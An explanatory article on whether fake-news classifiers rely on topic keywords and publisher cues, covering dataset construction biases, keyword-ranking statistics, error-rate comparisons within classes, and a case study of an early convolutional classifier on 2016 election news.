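# Do News Veracity Classifiers Rely on Topic Keywords? Keyword Lists, Shortcut Tests and Changing News

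## What is a news veracity classifier, and when is a topic word a shortcut?

A news veracity classifier is a statistical model that labels a news item "fake" or "real" based on its text. Interest in these models grew after the 2016 United States election, when false stories reached large audiences and fact-checkers could examine only a few of them. Many of the models use only the text, with no web search, database of facts or information about who shared the item. Even so, Verma notes in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) that accuracies above 99% are common on public collections of news.

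That is odd, because a person who wants to know whether a report is true usually has to look outside the report. One possible explanation is that the models pick up words for the people, places and events that happen to appear often in the fake part of a collection. These words are topic keywords, which show what a text is about but not whether its claims are true. A model that relied on them could score very well on its own collection without assessing any claims.

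### From labelled texts to a probability

Training starts from a collection of texts that already carry labels. The developer sets some of them aside for testing and turns every text into numbers. In the simplest design each word of the vocabulary has its own number, which grows with the word's frequency in the text and shrinks if many other texts contain it too (TF-IDF weighting). Logistic regression, the standard simple classifier, then gives each word a weight and adds everything up:

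z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

P(fake | text) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x₁ is the number for the first word, w₁ is its weight and b is a constant. A positive weight pushes the output towards "fake", and a negative weight pushes it towards "real". Training adjusts the weights so that the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible, with a penalty on very large weights. The model outputs "fake" when the probability is above a cutoff, normally 0.5.

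Larger models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which are neural networks already trained on huge amounts of general text, also use word order and context. Developers fit them to the labels in much the same way. For both kinds of model, the labels are the only information in the training about which items are true. If a name appears mostly in fake items, giving it a positive weight reduces the error, even if the name has nothing to do with what makes those items false.

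### Counting the errors

A confusion matrix is a two-by-two table that counts a classifier's outputs by predicted and actual label. Here, "fake" is the positive class. The counts below come from Verma's best simple model, a close relative of logistic regression, on 7,766 test articles from the ISOT corpus. This widely used corpus contains Reuters articles, labelled real, and articles from sites that fact-checkers had flagged, labelled fake.

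| | Model outputs "fake" | Model outputs "real" |
|---|---|---|
| **Item is fake** | 3,536 true positives | 44 false negatives |
| **Item is real** | 24 false positives | 4,162 true negatives |

If a platform acts on the classifier's output, a false positive suppresses a legitimate article and a false negative lets a fake one through.

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct, here 7,698 of 7,766, or 99.1%. Precision is the share of "fake" outputs that are correct, here 3,536 of 3,560, or 0.993. Recall is the share of fake items that the model catches, here 3,536 of 3,580, or 0.988. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.990. It drops sharply if either precision or recall is poor.

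All four figures depend on the cutoff. Average precision does not. It starts from a ranking of the texts by score and lowers the cutoff step by step, so that recall rises from 0 to 1. The usual implementation, scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, then averages the precision over all the steps, weighting each by the recall it added:

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Average precision is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly the class prior (the share of fake items in the set) for a random one. It is therefore not strictly comparable between sets with different class priors, although Verma treats it as unaffected by changes in the prior.

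### What a model can use

The invented sentence "WASHINGTON (Reuters) - The Senate approved the health bill on Tuesday" contains four kinds of information that a model could use. "Senate" and "health bill" are topic keywords. The dateline with the agency's name is a publisher cue, a trace of who published the text. The plain past tense and the weekday are part of the writing style. The fourth kind is the claim itself, that the Senate voted on the bill and approved it.

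Changing "approved" to "did not approve" reverses the claim but leaves the topic, publisher and style almost unchanged. A model that gives both versions the same probability is basing its prediction on something other than the claim.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, ran this test on whole articles. They took reports from The New York Times, deleted one "not" or "no" from each and inserted another where a language model rated it plausible. The originals counted as real and the altered versions as fake. Grover, then a leading detector of machine-written news, was trained on examples of this manipulation but reached only 53% accuracy, barely better than chance. With ten alterations per article, it reached 65%. The labels may explain some of the failure, because among the altered articles that human readers had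 missed, the inserted negation changed the meaning in only 60% of cases. Still, the result fits the point about style. Style has some value as a cue because people may write differently when they lie, but a small edit to an honest article leaves no such trace, and neither does a language model that writes true and false sentences in the same way.

A better reader often could not have judged veracity from the text alone. In a second experiment, Schuster and colleagues appended machine-written statements, some true and some false, to CNN reports and gave about 100 of them to two volunteers. The volunteer who had only the text scored an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71, while the one who could consult outside sources scored 0.84. With only one person per condition, the size of the gap means little, but larger exercises had similar results. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection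 Data and Evaluation*, a survey of 75 datasets, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2025) had eight experts and an AI system judge whether claims from 29 of the datasets were decidable. All nine found at least half of the claims undecidable without a search for evidence. The survey gives the example "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing which senator is meant. Longer texts were more often decidable because they supply more context.

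A large model may have learned enough facts in earlier training to reject a false statement about the capital of Greece. That knowledge helps less with news, because a report on this morning's vote describes an event that happened after the training text was written.

The four sorts of material overlap. A weekday in the first line is both general newspaper style and one agency's habit, and a name is both part of the claim and a sign of the topic. The important distinction is whether the classifier's output depends on what the text asserts about the name or only on its presence.

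### How datasets tie topic to label

A model can learn to classify news by topic only if the topics differ between the two classes, and the usual ways of building a dataset almost guarantee that they do.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2025), in *Yesterday's News*, distinguish between labelling claims, articles and publishers. Having experts check single claims gives the best labels, but it is slow and expensive, removes each claim from its context and leaves out everything unverifiable. Experts can also judge whole articles, although an article may contain twenty correct statements and one lie. The third method is to rate publishers and give each article its publisher's rating. This is cheap enough to label millions of articles, but some of the labels are plainly wrong. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, give the example of a Daily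 Mail report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The report was reliable and resembled what the BBC ran on the same day, but it is labelled "unreliable" because the Daily Mail is.

When articles take their labels from their publishers, anything that identifies a publisher predicts the label. Zhou and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels among sites, so that a site's label had nothing to do with its reliability. RoBERTa, given title and article, still reached 95.0% accuracy on held-out articles from the same sites, compared with 96.9% with the genuine labels. Memorising sites is therefore enough to reach such a score, though this does not prove that the model with genuine labels did only that. Topics help to identify sites. Verhoeven and colleagues observe that conspiracy and pseudoscience outlets tend to discuss completely separate topics from other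 outlets.

Mixed schemes have the same weakness. A common one takes fake items from fact-checking sites and fills the real class with items from a few mainstream publishers, so the two classes come from different sources and very likely cover different subjects.

Labels from fact-checkers avoid the crude publisher rule, but fact-checkers do not choose claims at random. PolitiFact, one of the largest American fact-checking organisations, says that it cannot check everything and selects the most newsworthy and significant claims. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020) describes how FactCheck.org concentrates on topics in the news, the party in power and people prone to misleading statements. If FactCheck.org finds early on that a claim is well supported, it never publishes the claim as checked. Its archive can therefore contain mostly false claims about a subject on which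 politicians are usually accurate.

The choice of topics also depends on who is choosing and what is in the news. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) compares two groups on X, volunteers who write notes on misleading posts and users who reply to posts with links to fact-checking sites. The two groups pick posts with significantly different mixes of topics. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined 112 checks by the British charity Full Fact of content that may have been made with AI. Politics figured in 71 of them, and the themes closely tracked mainstream news.

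Individual names can have the same effect. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (Chuai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes, another large American fact-checker, had checked between 2008 and 2023. The false statements were 20% more likely than the true ones to mention a politician, 88.1% more likely to mention a Democrat and 26.5% less likely to mention a Republican. More falsehoods about Democrats may have been in circulation, or the checkers may have selected more of them; we can't tell which without a sample of unchecked statements. In either case, a classifier trained on these statements can learn to treat a Democrat's name as a sign of "fake". Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in FakeNewsNet, a dataset drawn partly from a celebrity-gossip checker, where names such as "Brad", "Pitt" and "Jenner" are associated with the unreliable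 class.

Topic words can also become shortcuts when a team collects its fake items in one period and its real items in another, because the events of each period become associated with a label. Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany (2021), in *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*, found an extreme case in two popular Twitter datasets, Twitter15 and Twitter16. The first digits of a tweet's ID show roughly when it was posted. A simple model given only three of these digits, and no text, reached an F1 of 80.1% on Twitter15, averaged over four labels, where guessing gives about 25%. The words in the tweets vary with the dates, so they can also indicate the label. No tweet labelled "true" in either dataset contains "Clinton" or "Trump". In Twitter16, "Steve" is an almost certain sign of "false", because the dataset contains a dozen exact copies and some near copies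 of one false tweet about Steve Jobs.

### Is topic fair evidence?

It is not obvious that any of this is a fault. If most stories about some subject are false, a careful reader ought to be more suspicious of the next one, and one could say the same for a model. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, supports the objection:

P(fake | name) = P(name | fake) × P(fake) / [P(name | fake) × P(fake) + P(name | real) × P(real)]

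Suppose a collection holds 500 fake and 500 real items, and an actor's name appears in 90 of the fake ones and 10 of the real ones. Then P(name | fake) is 0.18 and P(name | real) is 0.02. The probability that a random item is fake is 0.5. If the item contains the name, the probability rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01), or 0.9, so someone who knew nothing else about the item would be right to guess "fake".

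A model that relies on the name labels all ten true reports "fake", including, say, the actor's accurate denial of the rumour. Its false positive rate on this subject is 100%, but these ten errors add only 2 percentage points to the rate across all 500 real items. A reader would want help recognising these true reports in particular, and the name can't provide it because it appears in both the true and the false reports.

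The 0.9 also applies only to this collection. In most settings real items are the large majority, as Pelrine and colleagues point out for Twitter, and Chuai and colleagues cite research that misinformation makes up a small part of the information most people consume. If the class prior falls from 50% to 5% and nothing else changes, the same rule gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.019), or about 0.32, so about two out of three items with the actor's name are real. The trained model still outputs 0.9 because its weights have not changed. A developer who knows the new class prior can correct this by lowering the constant b, but that does not work if the association itself changes. Once reputable newsrooms take up the story and the name appears in 18% of real items as well, it no longer helps to distinguish fake items from real ones. If those newsrooms cover the story more heavily than the fake sites do,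 the name becomes evidence that an item is real. In practice both changes tend to happen together. In Verma's audit, precision fell from 0.993 to 0.701 when the topics changed and the class prior went from 46% to 12%.

So the objection holds only if someone measures the share of fake items on a subject in the news stream where the model will run, and keeps that figure up to date. Even then, that figure is better suited to deciding which items a human should check first than to judging whether any one item is fake.

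Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, reject such cues for a different reason. They argue that features like topic, sentiment and style do not cause a text to be true or false. This seems too strict, since smoke does not cause fire but is still good evidence of one. A better reason to reject a topic word is that its link to the label comes from how somebody assembled the dataset and does not reliably hold outside it, which makes the word a shortcut. Their proposed test fits this second reason fairly well. They arrange the training data so that one kind of topic goes mostly with "fake" and another mostly with "real", then reverse the pairing in the test data. The switch should have little effect on a model that judges claims, but a model that has learned the pairing will be wrong most of the time.

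## How are keyword lists made from a classifier's correct predictions?

A keyword list suggests which topic words a classifier might rely on. It ranks words by how strongly they distinguish one group of predictions from another, usually the true positives (fake items called fake) from the true negatives (real items called real). If the classifier succeeds because of topic keywords, those words should stand out in this comparison. The method needs only texts, labels and outputs, so it works even for commercial models that outsiders cannot inspect.

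### Sorting and counting the texts

The analyst runs the trained model on texts it did not see in training. A large model may have memorised its training texts, so its correct predictions on them would show little about the cues it uses on new texts. Duplicates undo this precaution by putting training texts in the test set. In the ISOT corpus, Verma found that 1,739 of 8,978 test articles (19.4%) also occurred word for word in the training set before duplicates were removed. Duplicates also distort the word counts, as the repeated tweet about Steve Jobs does in Twitter16.

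If the collection is small, the analyst can split the texts into five parts and train five models, each on a different four of the parts. Every text then gets a prediction from the model that did not train on it.

The analyst sorts each text into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix and counts, for every word, how many texts in each cell contain it. Counting texts is safer than counting occurrences because a single article can repeat a phrase many times. In *フェイクニュース検出データセットにおける通時的バイアス*, Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2021) counted occurrences in 128 real and 123 fake articles, mostly about the 2016 US election. One of the ten strongest markers of real news was "smug style", which occurred only in real articles and most likely came from one essay on that theme.

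### Ranking the words

The score used to choose keywords has to compare the groups, because a word that tops the fake list can be just as prominent in the real one. In *How does Truth Evolve into Fake News?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2021) used Snopes to collect 950 sets of three texts, each with the true account of an event, a fake version and a later retelling of the fake. They extracted the top ten words of each kind of text by TF-IDF, and "trump" came first in all three lists.

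*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) examined flaws in several such scores. Its main example was speeches on abortion by Democrats and Republicans in the US Senate, but the same scores can compare true positives with true negatives. Subtracting one group's word proportions from the other's gave lists full of "to", "the" and "of", because very common words produce the largest differences by chance alone.

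Ratios avoid this problem. Let y₁ be the number of true positives that contain the word, out of n₁, and let y₂ and n₂ be the same counts for the true negatives. The smoothed log-odds score is

L = ln[(y₁ + 0.5) / (n₁ − y₁ + 0.5)] − ln[(y₂ + 0.5) / (n₂ − y₂ + 0.5)]

Each bracket holds the odds that a text in the group contains the word. The score is positive for words more typical of the true positives and negative for words more typical of the true negatives. Adding 0.5 keeps the score finite when no text in one group contains the word. With this score, rare words dominate the list, because a word that appears in only three texts can easily fall in one group by chance. In the Senate speeches, the top of the list was full of odd words such as "bankruptcy" and "Chinese".

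A common response is to set a minimum count. *AmbiFC* (2021), which introduced a dataset of claims with evidence, scored only two-word phrases that occurred more than 50 times. Monroe and colleagues object that the top places then go mostly to words just above the minimum. They also reject stop lists, which delete common words such as "the" before the ranking, because these would remove "her" from a debate about abortion. Many stop lists also include "not", which is a further reason for caution with news.

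Monroe and colleagues propose a better solution. They add an imaginary sample of text to each group, called a Dirichlet prior after the probability distribution that describes it. They count occurrences of words, but the arithmetic is the same for texts. If the imaginary sample holds α₀ texts, of which α contain the word, the score becomes

L′ = ln[(y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − ln[(y₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

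Giving every word the same small α leads back to the smoothed log-odds. In the informative version, α is α₀ times the word's share in some background collection, which pulls both groups towards the word's normal frequency. The next step is to divide the score by its standard error:

σ² ≈ 1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α) + 1/(y₂ + α) + 1/(n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)

z = L′ / σ

A rare word has a small count in at least one denominator, so its σ is large and its z is close to zero. Ranking the Senate words by z showed recognisable differences, with Republicans using "baby" more often and Democrats "woman". The informative prior then removed "the", "you" and "not" from the top twenty Republican words and brought in others, including "infant" and "brutal".

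Local mutual information (LMI) is the other common choice:

LMI = p(w, l) × ln[p(l | w) / p(l)]

Here l is one of the groups, p(w, l) is the share of all texts that contain the word w and belong to l, p(l | w) is the share of texts containing w that belong to l, and p(l) is the share of all texts that belong to l. Schuster, Shah and colleagues chose this measure in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) because p(l | w) alone favours rare phrases, since a phrase seen only once gets the maximum value of 1. Multiplying by p(w, l) lowers the scores of such phrases.

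By contrast, LMI tends to rank common phrases highly. Schuster and colleagues applied it to FEVER, a dataset of claims that annotators wrote and altered. The strongest marker of refuted claims was "did not", which makes sense, but "to be" came eighth although only half of its occurrences were in refuted claims. In the election articles of Murayama and colleagues, "donald trump" topped the fake list although only 42% of its occurrences were in fake articles. It still counted as a marker because fake articles contained less than 42% of all phrase occurrences.

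Suppose a model is given 1,000 fake and 1,000 real items and classifies 950 of each correctly. "WikiLeaks" appears in 285 of the true positives and 57 of the true negatives, while a misspelled surname appears in three true positives and no true negatives. The prior in the table adds 950 texts to each group, in which each word appears at the same rate as in all 1,900 correctly classified texts.

| Measure | "WikiLeaks" (285 and 57 texts) | Misspelled surname (3 and 0 texts) |
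|---|---|---|
| p(true positive given the word) | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Smoothed log-odds | 1.90 | 1.95 |
| Log-odds with informative prior | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| z | 9.5 | 1.2 |
| LMI | 0.077 | 0.001 |

Smoothed log-odds ranks a word found in three texts above a word found in 342. The prior shrinks both scores but does not change their order; only dividing by σ reverses it. For finding topic keywords, z and LMI are therefore the sensible choices, and z can also be used to test whether chance could explain a difference. However, the conventional threshold of 1.96 is too low here, because about 1,000 words in a vocabulary of 20,000 would exceed it in one direction or the other even if there were no real differences.

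### Tagging names and reading the passages

The analyst counts the topic keywords among the top words by running a named-entity recogniser, a program that marks people, places and organisations. *Analyzing the temporal dynamics of linguistic features contained in misinformation* (2025) used spaCy to find the entities in PolitiFact statements, and Murayama and colleagues used a similar program, Flair. The recogniser works best before the text is converted to lower case, because capital letters help to identify names.

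Event terms need more manual work. "WikiLeaks" is a name, but "emails" and "shutdown" are ordinary nouns that a named-entity recogniser does not tag, even if almost every text that contains them dates from the same few weeks. Checking the dates of the texts in which a word appears is a simple way to find such terms.

The analyst also has to read the words in context, since a tag does not show why a word is on the list. "Washington" is among the highest-weighted words in Verma's audit. A recogniser would tag it as a place, but it may well be a publisher cue left over from datelines. A relevant word can also look like noise, as "bankruptcy" does in a list about abortion. Monroe and colleagues traced it to a dispute over a Democratic senator's attempt to stop abortion clinic protesters from escaping fines by declaring bankruptcy.

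Reading some of a model's errors alongside its correct predictions can reveal mistakes that the correct predictions alone would not show. Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021), in *SS-BERT*, made this comparison for a classifier of toxic comments. For each of several words, such as "women" or "gay", they paired a comment that the model had correctly labelled toxic with one that it had wrongly labelled toxic. One of the false positives was "men and women are segregated in mosques."

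### Adding up attributions instead of texts

Counting texts doesn't use anything from inside the model. The alternative is to score how much each word contributed to the model's output, which is called the word's attribution, and combine these scores over many texts. In logistic regression, a word's attribution is its weight times the number of times it appears in the text. Neural networks need more complex methods.

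Guélorget, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *Combining vagueness detection with deep learning to identify fake news*, built a network that makes such scores fairly easy to compute. It slides small windows over the text, calculates a set of features at every word position and averages them across positions before the final decision. Because the last step is a weighted sum, each position contributes positively or negatively to the label "biased", their name for the fake class. The contribution also depends on nearby words, since the windows overlap.

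They averaged each word's contributions over all its occurrences and listed the adjectives and adverbs that occurred at least ten times. "Sociable" came first, with an average of 80.4 over 32 occurrences, and "entire" came eighth, with 41.5 over 2,246. Adding up the contributions instead gives about 93,000 for "entire" and 2,600 for "sociable". Averaging therefore favours rare words with a strong effect, while adding favours common ones, much as with the ranking formulas. Automatic part-of-speech tags also need checking, because the strongest "adjective" and "adverb" on the legitimate side were the names "Carly" and "Emily".

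Attributions should give a word a score close to zero if the model ignores it, however many fake items contain the word. This holds only if the attributions accurately reflect what the model computes. A list based on word counts does not depend on that assumption, but it can rank a word highly even if the model ignores it.

### Why an accurate model's list reproduces the dataset

When a model classifies nearly all items correctly, its true positives are nearly all the fake items and its true negatives are nearly all the real ones. Verma's best simple model missed only 44 fake articles, so for any word, the number of true positives containing it is at most 44 lower than the number of fake articles containing it. For true negatives and real articles, the difference is at most 24. An analyst could therefore get almost the same keyword list without the model, by ranking words using the labels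 alone.

In the "WikiLeaks" example, the word appears in 300 fake and 60 real items out of 2,000. Model A ignores it and is wrong about 5% of items, whether or not they contain the word. Model B uses it as a sign that an item is fake. Both models are right about 95% of the items in each class.

| | Model A (ignores the word) | Model B (uses the word) |
|---|---|---|
| True positives with the word | 285 of 950 | 300 of 950 |
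| True negatives with the word | 57 of 950 | 20 of 950 |
| Smoothed log-odds | 1.90 | 3.04 |
| z with informative prior | 9.5 | 11.8 |
| False positive rate with the word | 3 of 60 (5%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| False positive rate without it | 47 of 940 (5%) | 10 of 940 (1%) |
| False negative rate with the word | 15 of 300 (5%) | 0 of 300 (0%) |
| False negative rate without it | 35 of 700 (5%) | 50 of 700 (7%) |

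Both keyword lists have "WikiLeaks" near the top. Model B's scores are higher, but an analyst who has only one model cannot tell from the score alone whether it is unusually high. A valid test is to compute the same score from the labels, which gives 1.90. Model A matches this and Model B exceeds it. But the excess comes entirely from Model B's 100 errors, so examining those errors is more direct.

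The list can even show the opposite of how a model uses a word. Suppose a third model treats "WikiLeaks" as a sign of "real", and all 50 of its false negatives contain the word while none of its 50 false positives do. The word then appears in 250 true positives and 60 true negatives, which gives a smoothed log-odds of 1.66. The list still shows it as a strong marker of "fake", although the model uses it as evidence for "real". With these counts, 1.66 is the lowest possible score for any model that classifies 95% of each class correctly.

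*Detecting Fake News with Capsule Neural Networks* (2020) reports that its network classified a fake article as real, even though the article's two most frequent words, "trump" and "sanders", were more common in the fake training texts than in the real ones. A single article doesn't prove much, since other words may have outweighed these two, but it illustrates that a word's association with a label in the dataset doesn't necessarily determine how the model classifies a particular text.

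### Comparing errors within each true class

The solution is to compare texts that have the same true label. One comparison is between true positives and false negatives, which are all fake, and the other is between true negatives and false positives, which are all real. Because the label is constant within each comparison, the dataset's association between word and label can't produce a difference by itself.

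For Model A, "WikiLeaks" appears in 30% of both the true positives and the false negatives, and in 6% of both the true negatives and the false positives. For Model B, it appears in 32% of the true positives and none of the false negatives, and in 2% of the true negatives and 80% of the false positives. If the analyst ranked words by how much more common they are in a model's false positives than in its true negatives, "WikiLeaks" would be at or near the top for Model B and score about zero for Model A.

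One can express the same comparison as error rates. Research on fairness already uses this test for groups of people, and *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) gives the condition for equal false positive rates. With words in place of groups, it reads

P(output "fake" | real, word present) = P(output "fake" | real, word absent)

The condition for false negatives is the same with the classes exchanged. Model A meets both conditions, and Model B fails both. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) made this comparison for a toxicity classifier, using comments with and without references to identity groups. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) combined the results for many terms into one number, the false positive equality difference:

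FPED = Σ |FPR − FPR(w)|

FPR is the overall false positive rate, and FPR(w) is the rate among texts that contain the term w. "WikiLeaks" would add nothing to this sum for Model A and about 62 percentage points for Model B.

Some error analyses of fake news classifiers describe the misclassified articles without comparing them with correctly classified ones. *A Deep Learning Approach for Automatic Detection of Fake News* (2020) notes that the articles its model misclassified contained plenty of named entities. Most news articles do, so the observation would be more informative if compared with the number of named entities in correctly classified articles of the same class.

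Checking every word separately is slow, and combinations of words may matter too. In *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns*, Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues (2023) developed PREMISE, a method that searches for words and word combinations that distinguish a classifier's correct predictions from its errors. It follows the minimum description length principle, which favours the set of patterns that gives the shortest complete description of the data. PREMISE includes a pattern only if it shortens the description of the data by more than the length needed to describe the pattern itself, which keeps the set small and avoids near repetitions. For a veracity classifier, this search is best run separately on the fake and the real items. In Model B, "WikiLeaks" goes with correct predictions among the fake items and with errors among the real ones,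 so mixing the classes would obscure both effects.

### Few errors and difficult texts

A more accurate model leaves fewer errors to compare. Verma's best simple model has a false positive rate of 0.6%, so if a word appears in 60 real articles, the expected number of errors among them is about 0.36. Even if the word made errors five times as likely, the expected number would be below two.

The invented example has more errors and an extreme difference, so its result is clear. The 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate on "WikiLeaks" items is about 54% to 77% for Model B and 2% to 14% for Model A. A weaker effect would be hard to detect. If a model were wrong about 6 of the 60 real items, its false positive rate would be 10%, double the normal 5%, but the interval would run from just under 5% to 20%. With 600 such items and the same rate, the interval would narrow to about 8%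 to 13%.

Pooling the predictions from five-part training provides more errors to examine. Comparing the model's scores instead of its final outputs can also help. If real items with the word have clearly higher "fake" scores than real items without it, the word may be raising the scores, even if most of those items stay below the cutoff.

Texts that contain the word may also differ from other texts in other ways, and more data will not remove this problem. Suppose that stories based only on anonymous sources are fake 80% of the time and all others 20% of the time, whatever the subject, and that a model uses only the type of sourcing to label stories. Suppose also that 90% of the stories with "WikiLeaks" are based only on anonymous sources, compared with 30% of the rest. Out of 100 "WikiLeaks" stories, 26 are real and the model labels 18 of them fake, a false positive rate of 69%. Out of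 100 other stories, 62 are real and the model labels 6 of them fake, a rate of 10%. The model does not use the name, but its error rates are very similar to Model B's.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that when the true share of positives differs between two groups of people, false positive rates can differ even if the decision procedure treats nobody unfairly. For a veracity classifier, a gap in false positive rates is therefore good evidence that its errors vary with the topic, but weaker evidence that the topic word causes them.

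In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested language models on HateCheck, a collection of test sentences for hate-speech classifiers. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When Wang and Song used only sentences identical except for the group's name, the excess in false positives for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the 13 harmless sentences about Black people that the model had originally flagged contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

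Other gaps remained after the same check. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical sentences about other groups. Real news articles do not come in versions that differ only in one name, so an analyst who finds a gap for "WikiLeaks" has to look for real reports with similar sources, length and publishers, or remove the name and run the model again.

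## What have keyword lists and keyword-only models revealed?

*Machine Learning for Detection of Fake News* (O'Brien, 2018), a master's thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was an early attempt to explain a fake news classifier's outputs. O'Brien built a model to recognise the language of fake news without a list of bad websites or a database of facts. The model scored well, so O'Brien traced its outputs back to the phrases behind them. Later that year, *The Language of Fake News* (O'Brien, Latessa and colleagues, 2018) repeated the analysis and tested the model on articles about a subject it had not seen in training.

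### Thirty days of news around an election

The fake items were about 12,000 articles from 244 websites, taken from a public collection built with BS Detector, a browser extension that checks sites against a list of unreliable sources. The real items were more than 9,000 articles from The Guardian and just over 2,000 from The New York Times. All appeared between 26 October and 25 November 2016, the weeks around the US presidential election.

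Using the same 30 days for both classes stops a model from telling them apart by the events of different periods, which is possible with Twitter15, but the subjects still differed. "Hillary", "WikiLeaks" and "republican" were more prominent in the fake articles, while "football" and "love" were frequent in the real ones. The labels also came from the publishers, and the real class had only two publishers.

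O'Brien chose a simple convolutional network. It turns every word into a vector, a row of numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings. Then it slides 128 filters along the article, each covering three neighbouring words at a time, so an article of 1,000 words has 998 windows. Each filter calculates a value for every window, and the network keeps only the highest one, the filter's activation. The last step is a weighted sum:

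score for "real" = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₂₈a₁₂₈

Here a₁ is the activation of the first filter and w₁ is its weight. A second set of weights gives the score for "fake", and a standard formula turns the two scores into probabilities.

The best version classified 95.8% of 5,504 articles correctly, with 2,965 true positives, 2,307 true negatives, 134 false positives and 98 false negatives.

### From the score back to three words

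Since the score is a sum, each filter's contribution is its weight times its activation. O'Brien picked the filters with the largest contributions in either direction and found the three words that had produced each activation. For example, a filter with an activation of 2.5 and a weight of 0.8 for "real" adds 2.0 to that score. If the activation came from the window that starts at word 640, the method credits words 640 to 642 with that contribution. Many networks of this type combine filters of three, four and five words, but these would credit overlapping phrases several times. Using only three-word filters avoided this and reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

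In one fake article about aliens, tracing showed that "narrow spectral range" and "past week" were among the phrases that favoured "real", but the phrases about aliens had much larger weights and decided the outcome.

To get an overall list, O'Brien collected the ten strongest phrases of each kind from every article and sorted them into two pools. One pool held phrases that raised the "real" score or lowered the "fake" score, and the other held phrases that did the reverse. O'Brien then took the 1,000 most common words in each pool and deleted any that appeared in both. O'Brien and colleagues used nearly the same procedure for their published lists, but only on articles that mention Trump.

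These lists drew on all the articles, including the few that the network had misclassified. Leaving those out would have changed little. More importantly, the procedure ignored the articles' labels, so phrases that favoured "real" went into the "real" pool even when they came from fake articles. The lists are therefore based on attributions rather than word counts.

The lists still have two weaknesses. Credit goes to a window of three words, so a word can make a list merely because it often appears next to an influential one. Deleting words that appear in both pools also removes some of the strongest cues. A word that ranks 30th in the "fake" pool and 990th in the "real" pool is deleted, while one that ranks 995th and 1,005th stays.

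### What the lists contained

| | Favoured "real" | Favoured "fake" |
|---|---|---|
| **Nouns** | museum, opera, novelist, economist, survey | aliens, conspiracy, corruption, marijuana, traitors |
| **Verbs** | argued, declined, expected, suggested | hacked, leaked, revealed, rigging |
| **Adverbs** | largely, partly, possibly, sometimes | completely, obviously, totally, truly |

O'Brien concluded that the network had learned a difference in tone, with exaggeration and sweeping claims in fake news and careful wording in real news. The adverbs in the table support this, but they are a selection. The full "fake" list also includes the cautious adverbs "perhaps", "probably", "apparently" and "reportedly", and the "real" list includes "extremely", "fantastic" and "spectacular". There may well be a difference in tone, but a reader who wasn't expecting one could easily miss it in the full lists.

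Topic words are easier to spot. O'Brien conceded that "museum", "opera" and "novelist" refer to topics that fake news rarely covers. "Hacked", "leaked" and "rigging" look like event terms from the autumn of 2016, when WikiLeaks was publishing emails from Hillary Clinton's campaign and Trump was calling the election rigged. Other words are probably publisher cues, such as "donate", "reserved", "herein" and "translated" in the "fake" list, which sound more like notices at the bottom of a web page than journalism.

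The lists contain hardly any names, but this proves little because O'Brien had deleted every word missing from an English dictionary before training, to remove proper nouns. The rule about shared words would also have removed any name common in both pools. Some names survived because the dictionary contained them. "Oliver" is on the "real" list, and "trump", an ordinary English word, is among the most frequent words in the phrases that activated one of the filters. Another filter responded to phrases with "England", "Wales", "Oxford" and "MP", and a third to phrases with "coach" and "league".

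*A Deep Learning Approach for Automatic Detection of Fake News* reports a different result for a network trained on texts with the names left in. The network's attention weights set how much each word counts in its summary of the text. In the one example shown, "President" and "Donald" had some of the highest weights.

### Which real articles the network called fake

O'Brien also reported the errors by newspaper section. Readers can use these figures to compare errors across sections among articles with the same true label, which a keyword list doesn't show, although the thesis doesn't make this comparison.

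The sports sections of the two newspapers, including The Guardian's separate football section, supplied 1,470 articles, or about 13% of the real ones. If errors had nothing to do with subject, about 18 of the 134 false positives should have come from these sections, but only two did. The opinion section of The New York Times supplied 186 articles, less than 2% of the real ones, but 19 of the false positives. The network's errors therefore varied with the kind of article, and it rarely misclassified sports articles, a subject the fake sites seldom covered. Opinion columns also differ from match reports in style, so the difference in errors could be due to subject, tone or both.

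The publisher seems to matter as well. The New York Times accounts for 59 of the 134 false positives but less than a fifth of the real articles. If the test set contained the two newspapers in their usual proportions, the network wrongly labelled about 13% of the New York Times articles "fake" and about 4% of the Guardian articles. Its training data contained more than four times as many Guardian articles as New York Times articles.

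### A page footer that decided the label

Guardian pages ended with share buttons, followed by the words "Reuse this content". In the downloaded text, the button labels ran together into strings such as "FacebookShare". The dictionary filter deleted these strings and left "on on on on on this content" at the end of the articles. About four-fifths of the real articles came from The Guardian, so a classifier could use this remnant alone to tell most real articles from fake ones.

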